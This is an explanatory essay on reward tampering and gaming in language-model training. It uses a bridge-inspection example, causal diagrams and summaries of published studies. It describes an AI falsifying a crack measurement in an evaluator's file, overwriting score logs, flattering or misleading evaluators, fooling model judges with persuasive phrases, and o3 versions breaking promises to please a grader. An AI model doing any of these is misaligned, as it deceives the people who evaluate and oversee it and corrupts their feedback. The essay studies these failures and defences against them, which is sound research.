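# Legitimate and tampering routes from an AI's answer to its score

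## How an answer leads to a score

Many AI systems learn from scores. A language model writes an answer, an evaluator (a person or another model) reads and scores it, and a training program uses the score to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called a reward. Designers want the score to reflect how well the answer does its task. But an answer can also change files, programs and people's minds, and some of these changes raise the score without making the answer better.

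*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. The paper distinguishes this from gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in the evaluation without changing the evaluation itself. To distinguish one high score from another, we therefore have to trace how each answer led to its score.

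### From the question to the training update

An engineer looks after a steel road bridge. Inspectors have found a crack in one of its beams, and she asks a language model whether the beam can stay in service. The model has access to the inspection file, which contains photographs and a table of measurements. It answers that the beam can stay in service for six months, under a weight limit, if someone measures the crack every month. The engineer reads the answer and may open the file to compare the crack length in the answer with the one in the table. Then she types a score of 7, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a small program writes it to a log that the training run later reads.

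The effect of the 7 depends on the learning algorithm. In policy-gradient methods, which are common in the training of language models, a simple version of the update is

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(A | Q)

Here Q is the question, A the answer, and πθ(A | Q) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives that answer. R is the score, b a baseline such as the average score of other answers to the same question, and α a small step size. With a baseline of 5, a score of 7 shifts the parameters to make this answer more probable, while a score of 3 would make it less probable. The model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so the shift carries over to similar questions about other bridges.

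The formula does not depend on how R came to be 7. If a fault in the log had turned a 4 into a 7, the model would have received the same update.

### Seven nodes and nine arrows

Causal influence diagrams depict such a process to help people reason about what a score-maximising system would have an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines them as directed acyclic graphs, meaning nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Decision nodes, which most authors draw as squares, are the choices of the system under study. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities it maximises, and no arrow leaves them. Every other node is a chance node, drawn as a circle.

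An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which shows information available to the system when it makes that decision. In the bridge case, information links would run from the question and the contents of the file to the answer.

A causal arrow represents more than a correlation. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with the example of a lawn sprinkler. A farmer who notices that the sprinkler has been running can infer something about the season. If the farmer switches it on, that inference fails, and only things downstream of the sprinkler change, such as how slippery the pavement is. Arrows represent the effects of interventions like this one. An arrow from the answer to the engineer's mood means that a different answer could have changed her mood. Good moods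 and good answers occurring together would not be enough to justify drawing it. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and a route is a directed path from the answer to the score.

The bridge case needs seven nodes.

| Letter | Type | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| A | decision | the model's whole output: the text and any commands it issues |
| L | chance | the link between the facts and what the engineer sees, here the inspection file |
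| E | chance | what the engineer sees, including the answer |
| H | chance | her standing beliefs, preferences, standards and mood |
| J | chance | her judgement of the answer's merit |
| F | chance | the scoring rule and the records, including the log |
| R | utility | the score that trains the model |

Nine arrows join them: A→E, A→L, L→E, E→J, E→H, H→J, J→R, A→F and F→R. None of these is an information link, because the diagram takes the question and the model's knowledge of the file as given.

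On the merit route, A→E→J→R, the engineer sees the answer and judges how well it deals with the crack, and her judgement becomes the score. If the designers' assumptions hold, a high score on this route is a sign of a good answer. An answer that only looks thorough follows the same arrows, so the diagram alone does not distinguish merit from gaming.

Suppose the model can write to the folder with the inspection file, and its output includes a command that changes the crack length in the table from 90 millimetres to 9 millimetres. This is input tampering, A→L→E→J→R. The engineer checks the model's reassuring answer against the altered table and gives it a score of 9. Her judgement may be sound, given the information she has.

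Feedback tampering, A→F→R, bypasses her judgement. A command in the output overwrites the 4 in the log with a 10, or edits the program so that it writes a 10 whatever she types.

On the remaining route, A→E→H→J→R, the answer changes the engineer rather than any file. For example, it praises her earlier reports until she reads it generously, or it wrongly persuades her that cracks of this length never grow. Both are evaluator-state tampering. But an answer that teaches her something true about metal fatigue follows the same route, so a change in H is not by itself evidence that anything has gone wrong.

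The nine arrows allow a fifth path, A→L→E→H→J→R, in which the falsified table also changes what she believes about cracks in general. This path combines input tampering with a change in the evaluator, and it would matter most for the next beam.

The seven-letter diagram condenses several published diagrams but does not itself appear in any paper. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw a system that acts over many time steps. They want its actions to earn reward by changing the state of the world, and they mark two other paths to reward. One runs through the parameters of the reward function, which F represents here. The other runs through the parameters that govern how the world appears to that function, which L represents. H comes from a diagram in *Agent Incentives* of a content recommender and its user's opinions. The condensed version covers one answer and one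 score, so it leaves out any effect that lasts into the next question.

It also leaves out the beam. The answer does not alter the steel before the engineer enters her score, so no route runs through the steel. The score cannot depend directly on the steel either, because the engineer cannot observe the inside of the beam. She has only photographs and a table, so her score can reflect the crack only as they show it. A more recent diagram of this kind, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), shows an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences those measurements, but the developers have no reading of it, so there is no arrow from sunshine to the utility node.

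### Reading incentives from the diagram

What would a system that maximises R have reason to influence? Everitt and colleagues make the question exact with the notion of an instrumental control incentive. Take an optimal policy π\*, that is, a way of answering that gets the highest expected score. Now keep everything as it is under that policy except one variable X, and give X the value it would have had if the answer had been some other answer a. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, a swap of this kind changes the expected score:

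E[R with X as it would be under a | context] ≠ E[R | context]

Both expectations assume the optimal policy, and the context is what the system knows when it decides.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the best-scoring answer contains a correct assessment and a paragraph of praise, and that its expected score is 9. Now suppose the engineer still sees the whole answer, but her state of mind is the one that the same answer without the praise would have produced. If the expected score falls to 7, her state of mind contributed to the score, and there is an incentive on H, provided this holds for every optimal policy. If the expected score stays at 9 whatever alternative answer determines her state of mind, there is no incentive on H. The praise may still have cheered her up, but the definition deliberately excludes such side effects.

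Computing such expectations requires numbers that designers rarely have, but the arrows in the diagram are enough to settle part of the question. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. Both halves of the path are necessary. If no path leads from the answer to X, X has the same value whatever the answer is, so the swap changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the score, the swap changes X but not the score.

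Everitt and colleagues also prove a weaker form of the converse. If there is a path, some set of numbers that fits the diagram yields an incentive, but the actual numbers may not.

In the bridge diagram, L, E, H, J and F all lie on paths from A to R, so the test cannot rule out an incentive on any of them. If the designers move the log and the scoring program to a machine that the model's commands cannot reach, they remove the arrow A→F. No path from A then passes through F, so the incentive on F is gone. This holds whatever the scoring rule is, however clever the model is, and however many points tampering would have earned.

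H is harder because the engineer has to read the answer, and reading it may change her. The recommender in *Agent Incentives* has the same problem. It chooses posts to get clicks, but posts also influence the user's opinions, which in turn influence clicks, so the system may gain by making people more emotional and therefore more predictable. The proposed fix keeps the arrow from posts to opinions but rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions brings no reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) extend this idea to training goals that count only effects along chosen routes, but they warn that the system may still affect the protected variable as a side effect.

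Everitt and colleagues write that a diagram can show that instrumental goals are absent, but not that they are present, because an arrow means only that one thing may influence another. This engineer's standards, for example, might not change however much praise she reads. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, since it looks the same whether tampering adds a tenth of a point or five.

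A missing arrow, however, is a strong claim, and people get such claims wrong. The same authors give the example of a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Anyone diagramming the game in good faith would have left out the arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score.

### Available, rewarded, planned

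A route is available if the answer can actually affect the score along that path. Whether training rewards using the route and whether the model plans to use it are two further questions.

For example, if the model's commands can write to the score log, the feedback route is available. It may have no effect for years because no answer contains such a command. But suppose one training answer in many thousands includes a clean-up command that accidentally corrupts the log, so that the program reads a 10. The update makes that output more probable. Training has then rewarded the route, even though neither the model nor anyone else had it in mind. The model would be planning to use the route only if it represented the log as the source of its score and issued the command for that reason.

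*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that in policy-gradient training, reward makes certain computations more likely to recur in similar situations, but does not automatically create thoughts about reward. Turner therefore objects to the way much writing about AI risk has moved from "training rewards it" to "the model wants it" without an argument. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so those grow stronger. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no evident motive to seize the button, because nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about pressing it.

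Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with high reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about fitness. He thinks the theorems that guarantee convergence on a reward-maximising policy don't apply, because they require a system to explore every option and no real system does.

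*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a web forum, reports that the writer gwern disputed Turner's objection, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner has since given up one of his arguments. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he concedes that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He considers the danger more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a system that puts reward first.

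Even if Turner is right about motives, he has not shown that tampering routes are harmless, because false tens in the log are a problem for an engineer whether or not the model intended them. In case a system hits the reward button by accident while exploring, he advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee what pressing it would do. That advice makes sense only if an accidental press would make the next one more likely. Everitt and colleagues similarly do not assume that a system needs advanced causal reasoning to use a tampering route, and they quote Daniel Dennett's remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

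A model's motives affect what it will do when circumstances change, and scores alone are a poor guide to them. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training strategy based only on behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even when every evaluation during training is correct. Training could instead produce a system that simulates the evaluation and gives whatever answer would pass, and this system would be indistinguishable from an honest one on the training questions.

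One way to distinguish them is to change what a model believes about its evaluator and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader (the automated evaluator) that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

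A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A parallel test used harmless coding style choices across 14 evaluations. The pull of the grader's supposed preference also trended upward over the run in that test, while the pull between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little.

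This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that act on beliefs about their evaluator, at least in versions that never had safety training. The evidence depends on the contrast, because the documents seem to have made honesty more salient in general and lowered some of the rates on their own. The measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else.

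Cheating and aiming at the score can each occur without the other. In the shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a model that has learned to mark every difficult software test as one to skip. It cheats by habit and need not reason about reward. The late version of o3 broke its promise in order to please a grader, but it did not tamper with the grader or its records. In the bridge case, a model of that sort could aim at the engineer's 10 and still send its answer along A→E→J→R, as any other model would.

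## The evaluator's judgement of the answer's merits

The three arrows in the merit route, A→E→J→R, stand for several steps. The engineer reads the answer, works out what it claims, checks the claims she can check, judges how good the assessment is, and turns that judgement into a number. The score reflects merit only if she does each step well.

### From reading to a number

The evaluator has to take in every part of the answer that the conclusion depends on. If she stops before the paragraph on the weight limit, an answer without a weight limit would earn the same score. She also has to work out what the model claimed. "The crack is within tolerance" can mean several things, and a vague answer scores well if she supplies the meaning she expected.

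Checking matters most, and the evaluator can check an answer only against what is in the file. Suppose two answers are identical except that one includes the claim that the crack has stopped growing, and the file doesn't contain enough to confirm or refute it. Her score cannot depend on whether the claim is true, so training on her scores does not favour true claims of this kind over false ones. If the two answers also differ in tone, the tone may determine which scores higher.

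She then weighs what she has found. A wrong crack length should count against an answer more than a misspelt beam number, and her knowledge of metal fatigue, which is part of H, helps her see which errors matter. The merit route relies on H as it was before the answer arrived.

Last, she applies a standard. If the baseline b in the update rule is an average over answers to the same question, a more lenient standard that adds two points to every score doesn't change the update, unless it is so lenient that everything gets a 10. But if she adds two points only to the answers she reads after lunch, the update makes those answers more probable whatever they contain.

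### Tampering as a breach of intended conditions

Designers who train on the evaluator's scores assume that her judgement works roughly as it should. Everitt and colleagues build their definition of tampering on such assumptions. The user of a system assumes, often implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that the reward function in use will come to match the intended one if they do. A system tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by making some of those conditions fail.

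In their example, an agent in a small grid should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on them. The agent is not supposed to walk around the user or step on the switches. An agent that simply maximises reward sets both rewards to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

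In the diagram of this grid, one arrow from the agent's action to the reward function represents both visiting the user and stepping on a switch. The designers want the agent to visit the user, but they count stepping on the switch as tampering. They also count walking around the user as tampering, although this leaves the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues therefore write that this kind of tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process), the usual formal model of states, actions and rewards. Someone must also specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions should hold.

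Input tampering depends on intentions in the same way. Everitt and colleagues define it as moving the relation between the facts and the reward function's input outside an intended range. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but that change is within the intended range. In the bridge case, a model that enlarges a photograph of the crack also stays within the range, while one that falsifies the table does not, even though both act along A→L.

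Few people would write such conditions down for a bridge engineer, but a plausible list would include these:

- The photographs and the table are as the inspectors left them, apart from harmless changes of presentation (L).
- The engineer sees the whole answer and can open the file (E).
- She has the time and the knowledge to check the claims that the conclusion depends on (H and J).
- Her standards stay the same from one answer to the next, and if reading changes her beliefs, it does so because she has learned something true (H).
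- The number she types expresses her view of the assessment, and not, for instance, her wish to finish early (J→R).
- The program records the number she types, and the training run reads that number (F).

Some of these conditions can fail without the model doing anything. If the evaluator has three minutes and the file holds two hundred photographs, she cannot check much, whatever the answer contains. The model did not cause that failure, so on this definition it has not tampered, though it may benefit. A harder case is an answer so long that reading it uses up her time for checking. Whether that answer breaches a condition or merely exploits a limit depends on whether the designers meant to give her enough time for any answer or only for answers of ordinary length, which they probably never decided.

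### Gaming along the same arrows

Suppose the engineer scores two answers to her question. One gives a sound assessment in three plain sentences. The other reaches the wrong conclusion in two pages, with headings, figures to two decimal places and no sign of doubt. She gives the sound answer a 6 and the unsound one an 8. The file and her beliefs about cracks and standards have not changed, and the log records the scores she typed, so both scores came by the route A→E→J→R.

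This is gaming in the narrow sense, which leaves the evaluation unchanged. Everitt and colleagues once use the word more broadly, calling input tampering a type of gaming because altered evidence fools the reward function.

Even in the narrow sense, the boundary between gaming and tampering depends on which conditions are listed as intended. Someone might add the condition that detail and a firm tone go together with careful work. Training can break that condition too, because a model that earns points for detail may learn to supply detail without the care. Gaming would then count as tampering. The distinction works only if the intended conditions describe the evaluation (the file, the engineer, the log) and not the answers being evaluated.

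Sorting high scores by the nodes they pass through therefore misses gaming altogether. The answer itself has to come apart. Write c for the features that bear on how well the answer does its task and s for all the others, so that her judgement is J = g(c, s, H). An answer can game her if some change from s to s′ raises her judgement while c stays the same:

g(c, s′, H) > g(c, s, H)

The usual candidates for s are length, formatting, a confident tone and agreement with what the evaluator already believes. If the engineer already thinks the beam is safe, she may accept a reassuring answer more readily, and this requires no change in her. Praise that puts her in a generous mood would go through H instead, though the two can be hard to tell apart in a human reader.

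Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw a graph of this kind in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their graph is for reward models, which learn to predict human judgements and then supply the score in training. The question and the answer together determine causal factors, which matter to the true reward, and non-causal factors, such as length or style. In an ordinary reward model, both sets of factors have an arrow to the predicted reward. Yang and colleagues trace reward hacking, meaning high predicted reward without better behaviour, to the arrow from the non-causal factors.

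### Convincing readers who have little time

Training on human approval might strengthen whatever features win approval, good or bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model against a reward model.

In the reading task, a model received a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), a question and two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five readers hired online had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with the story in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before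 or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct decisions.

The team trained the reading model against two reward models. One imitated people's evaluations of answers and arguments in this task, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, imitating the simple checks evaluators had made in a pilot study.

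| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

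Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in correctness cannot affect it. Evaluators did not put in less effort either, as the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

After training, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with subtler fallacies, and readers found its fabricated evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on tests instead of reading the code. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. Models the team trained on correctness itself misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

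How much of this would happen in ordinary training is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and re-ran part of the experiment. They found that the reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only the first 482 tokens of each story. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened one did not contain enough information to settle the question. In their re-run, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

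They then repaired the setting that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Chandna and colleagues attribute all of the reward hacking in this setting to the missing text, but one of their own runs doesn't fit that explanation. When they kept the new model and the step-by-step reasoning but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward no longer rose as accuracy fell. The full text explains the gain in accuracy, but the change of model or prompting seems to have been enough to end the reward hacking.

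The critics did not repeat the human study, and they repaired only one of the three settings. The programming result may be more robust. The training code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could favour dense code. But in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

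That version also includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that popular training software often cuts off long texts. They add that people with limited time cannot check long documents either, so a reward model that isn't given the story imitates a realistic evaluator. The point about people is somewhat persuasive, since hardly anyone can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

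The evaluator in training did not have the story, so the merit route had no checking step. The reward depended on how the argument sounded rather than whether it matched the story, and the resulting arguments then persuaded people who did have the story. Wen and colleagues give good evidence that this can happen when nobody checks the arguments in training, but much weaker evidence that it happens when the evaluator can check them.

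### Persuasive wording and model judges

An experimenter can isolate gaming by holding an answer's content fixed and changing only its wording. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models as judges. GPT-4o wrote deliberately flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and people reviewed them. The team then added seven kinds of persuasive phrases to the solutions and had 14 models score them for correctness from 0 to 5. The kinds included "consistency", a claim that the judge has approved such reasoning before, and "reciprocity", a request that the judge reward the effort that went into the solution.

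Across four judges and six benchmarks, the consistency phrases raised the average score in 22 of 24 cases, the reciprocity phrases in 23, and appeals to pity in only 7. When the consistency phrases raised the score, the average increase was 3.55%. This figure overstates their typical effect because it leaves out the cases in which the score fell. Their largest effect was on one benchmark with GPT-3.5-turbo, where the average score rose 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19.

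Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable, but only certain phrases raised the scores GPT-4o gave. Its published averages rose in 14 of 42 combinations of phrase and benchmark and fell in the other 28. Claiming that most people agree with the solution lowered the average on every benchmark. The reasoning model o4-mini also gave lower scores in response to some phrases, and on one benchmark the same claim lowered a solution's score by 17.9%. Hwang and colleagues welcome this caution, but such a judge is still responding to wording and might mark down a correct solution for a clumsy sentence.

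The scores without any persuasion are more worrying. GPT-3.5-turbo gave these flawed solutions between 3.88 and 4.40 out of 5 on average, and GPT-4o gave them between 2.58 and 3.29. Part of that may be fair credit for sound method, but the models' failure to check the solutions properly seems to have raised the scores much more than the persuasive phrases did, which added at most a few tenths of a point.

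Small effects can still matter in training, because the update depends on differences between answers' scores. If a stock phrase consistently adds a tenth of a point, training reinforces it slightly each time. The phrases also worked when a judge compared two solutions directly. With Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge, one set of solutions won 36% of its comparisons unaltered and 42% with a consistency phrase added. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some phrases but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect, because it often used the persuasive phrase in its justification.

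The effect is easier to place in the diagram for these judges than for human readers. Reading a solution doesn't change a judge's parameters, so the phrases have no lasting state to change, and their effect belongs to E→J. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers only mathematics, so the effects may differ in size for newer judges or for bridge reports.

### Training a reward model to ignore features

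Developers can try to train a reward model that does not respond to irrelevant features, instead of warning a judge about them. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers where a person preferred one to the other. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the predicted reward and σ converts any number into a probability. If people chose longer answers more often, the model learns to reward length. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that more data of the same kind will not fix this, because the data itself is biased.

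An early method for length, in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), rests on the assumption that certain features confound length with quality and that training can disentangle them, so that separate parts of the model handle each. Wang and colleagues start from a more general requirement, counterfactual invariance. If Z is a feature that ought not to matter, and T(z) is the question and answer as they would have been with Z set to z, then for all values z and z′ the reward should satisfy

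r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

Nobody can observe both sides of this equation. Given an answer of 100 words, there is no fact in the data about what the same answer would have been at 50. Wang and colleagues therefore impose a weaker condition that follows from invariance in their causal graph, namely that the reward should be statistically independent of Z. For length, they sort answers into bins and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

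loss = −E[log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))] + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. The sum runs over pairs of bins, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

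They tested it by planting a bias toward agreeing with the user. Each question came with a user's tentative suggestion, and the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. They then trained language models against each reward model and drew 50 responses to every test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of the questions, compared with 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. In a separate test on length, reward models with a heavier penalty ranked shorter answers higher.

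In the agreement test's template, the user's suggestion is always correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true, and a good answer should presumably agree with a correct engineer. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken the pull of a stock phrase, but not that the resulting model would contradict a user who was wrong.

Requiring independence can also make scores less accurate. Suppose careful writers both reach sounder conclusions and write longer reports. A perfect judge of soundness would then give longer reports higher scores on average, even while ignoring length, and the penalty would move those scores away from the correct ones. Something similar may have happened in one test on film reviews, in which positive reviews were deliberately tied to particular topics. For the topic of acting, the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias from −20.94 to −7.68, but accuracy on reviews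 that mention acting fell from 72% to 61%. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias less, to −13.24, and raised accuracy to 86%. On restaurant reviews, both versions reduced bias and improved accuracy, so the penalty does not always make scores less accurate.

These methods require a person to name Z in advance, and Yang and colleagues object that nobody can anticipate every feature a model might exploit. Their alternative, CausalRM, works without a named feature. It divides the reward model's internal representation of the question and answer into two parts and predicts the reward from only the "causal" part. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training also adjusts the representation to make this predictor fail.

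CausalRM's average reward varied little with the length of answers to mathematics problems (standard deviation 0.03), whereas the rival reward models' average rewards varied much more and tended to be lower for longer answers. Yang and colleagues also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training answers, then added it at random to both answers in the test pairs. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7 points. Language models trained against CausalRM solved 74.0% of problems on the main mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for those trained against the ordinary reward model.

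CausalRM still depends on an assumption about relevance, though a less visible one. It learns what belongs in the causal part, which determines the reward, only from which answers people preferred. If engineers reliably prefer confident reports, confidence predicts their choices, so the training objective pushes it into the causal part. The planted phrase also predicted preferences but had little effect on CausalRM's reward, perhaps because another term in the objective limits how much information the causal part can hold. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one phrase, and nothing in the objective separates what people prefer from what they ought to prefer. Wang and colleagues concede a similar point in a footnote explaining that by "true" causality they mean what the user believes to be true.

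The task also determines which features are irrelevant. A claim that an expert has approved a mathematics solution adds nothing, because the judge can follow the working. In a bridge report, a real approval from the engineer who designed the beam would be evidence, provided the reader could confirm it. A firm tone helps if the report's measurements are good, but it is a fault if they are poor. A report may be longer because it is padded or because it includes the schedule for the monthly measurements.

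The features that misled people in the study by Wen and colleagues are even harder to treat this way. Their trained model won approval with consistent arguments and evidence that appeared to fit. In most reports those are reasons to give a high score, and a reward model that ignored them would score less accurately. In this report they are merits only if the quoted measurements are in the file and the conclusion follows from them, which the engineer has to check herself.

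## Input tampering: changing what the evaluator sees

If the model has changed 90 millimetres to 9 in the file's table, even an engineer who carefully checks the reassuring answer against the table will find that it matches.

### Separating the facts from the view of them

Everitt and colleagues model this with an equation for what the reward function receives at time t:

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

S_t stands for the features of the world that matter to the task, and O_t for the observation that reaches the reward function. Θ^O_t describes how those features appear in the observation. An agent tampers with the input when its actions push Θ^O outside the intended range.

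In the bridge diagram, Θ^O corresponds to L and O_t to E. The published diagram contains the path A₁ → Θ^O₂ → O₂ → R₂, where an action at step 1 changes the relation at step 2, which changes the observation and therefore the reward. The bridge version, A→L→E→J→R, is one arrow longer because a person's judgement comes between the observation and the score. The path shows only that an incentive may exist.

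A variant of the grid with rocks and diamonds shows how the incentive can arise. The agent sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and the reward function sees the same four. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the most recent view of the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view, and another square adds fake rocks. The fakes travel with the agent, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

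The grid contains one real diamond, and the intended solution is to step up, then step right to push the diamond into the goal area. But the agent gets the most reward, with the reward function unchanged, by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

An agent that shares its view with the reward function has some reason not to tamper with it, because the fakes also hide the real squares from the agent, which may need to see them. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate observations. It is also weak in the bridge case, because the model has already read the original table and loses little by falsifying the copy that the engineer will open.

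### A picture in front of the camera

If a robot holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera, the camera still works normally. If S_t meant the entire state of the world, including the photograph, the relation between S_t and the image would be unchanged, so the definition would miss an obvious case of tampering.

Everitt and colleagues avoid this by limiting S_t to task-relevant features, so that the photograph belongs to Θ^O. They define the relation, somewhat loosely, as they admit, by how changing such a feature would affect the input a moment later. Moving the real diamond changes the image when the view is clear, but not when the photograph is in the way.

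The altered table fails the same test. If the crack had been 30 millimetres long when the inspectors measured it, the original table would have listed 30, but the altered one would still list 9.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early experiment in which a robot was trained on human judgements to grasp objects. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

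Whether the robot tampered is debatable. Its hand has to enter the picture to grasp anything, and the designers had probably never decided which positions were acceptable. It is clearer that the evaluation went wrong because, from that angle, the evaluators could not tell a grasp from a near miss. The white lines gave them a way to tell the difference.

### The delusion box

The general problem is older than this model of it. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), use the term "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Along with each ordinary action, the agent chooses a program d, and the box applies d to whatever the world sends back:

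o = d(oᵉ)

Here oᵉ is the observation from the world and o is the one that reaches the agent. At first, d passes everything through unchanged.

Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show a 1 every time. Let P be the agent's confidence that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

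P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is about 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average and about 91% if it earns 0.9, so doing well honestly delays the switch but does not prevent it.

A fixed goal doesn't help if the agent's code checks for success by looking at observations, because the box can supply the shortest sequence that passes the check. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only one that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, since doing so would cut it off from the world it is trying to learn about. Most of their argument is informal, and no computer could run their idealised agents exactly. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general reinforcement learning, illustrates the problem with a grid in which one square lets the agent modify its sensors, after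 which every observation can carry a reward of about 10¹⁶.

### False claims and corrupted evidence

Input tampering is harder to define for text than for cameras, because the model's answer is part of what the engineer sees. If every false sentence the engineer sees counted as input tampering, every wrong answer would be tampering.

But designers assume that the file, not the answer, matches the facts, within the limits of the inspectors' instruments. The evaluation is meant to find out whether the answer's claims are true. So we can separate the claims the engineer sees from the evidence she uses to check them, and ask whether her check would still expose a false claim.

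An answer might give the beam's permitted load as 40 tonnes when the file lists 14. The error may be dangerous, but the evidence against it is intact, so an engineer who looks up the figure will catch the mistake. If she gives the answer a 9 without looking it up, the fault lies in the checking step of the merit route.

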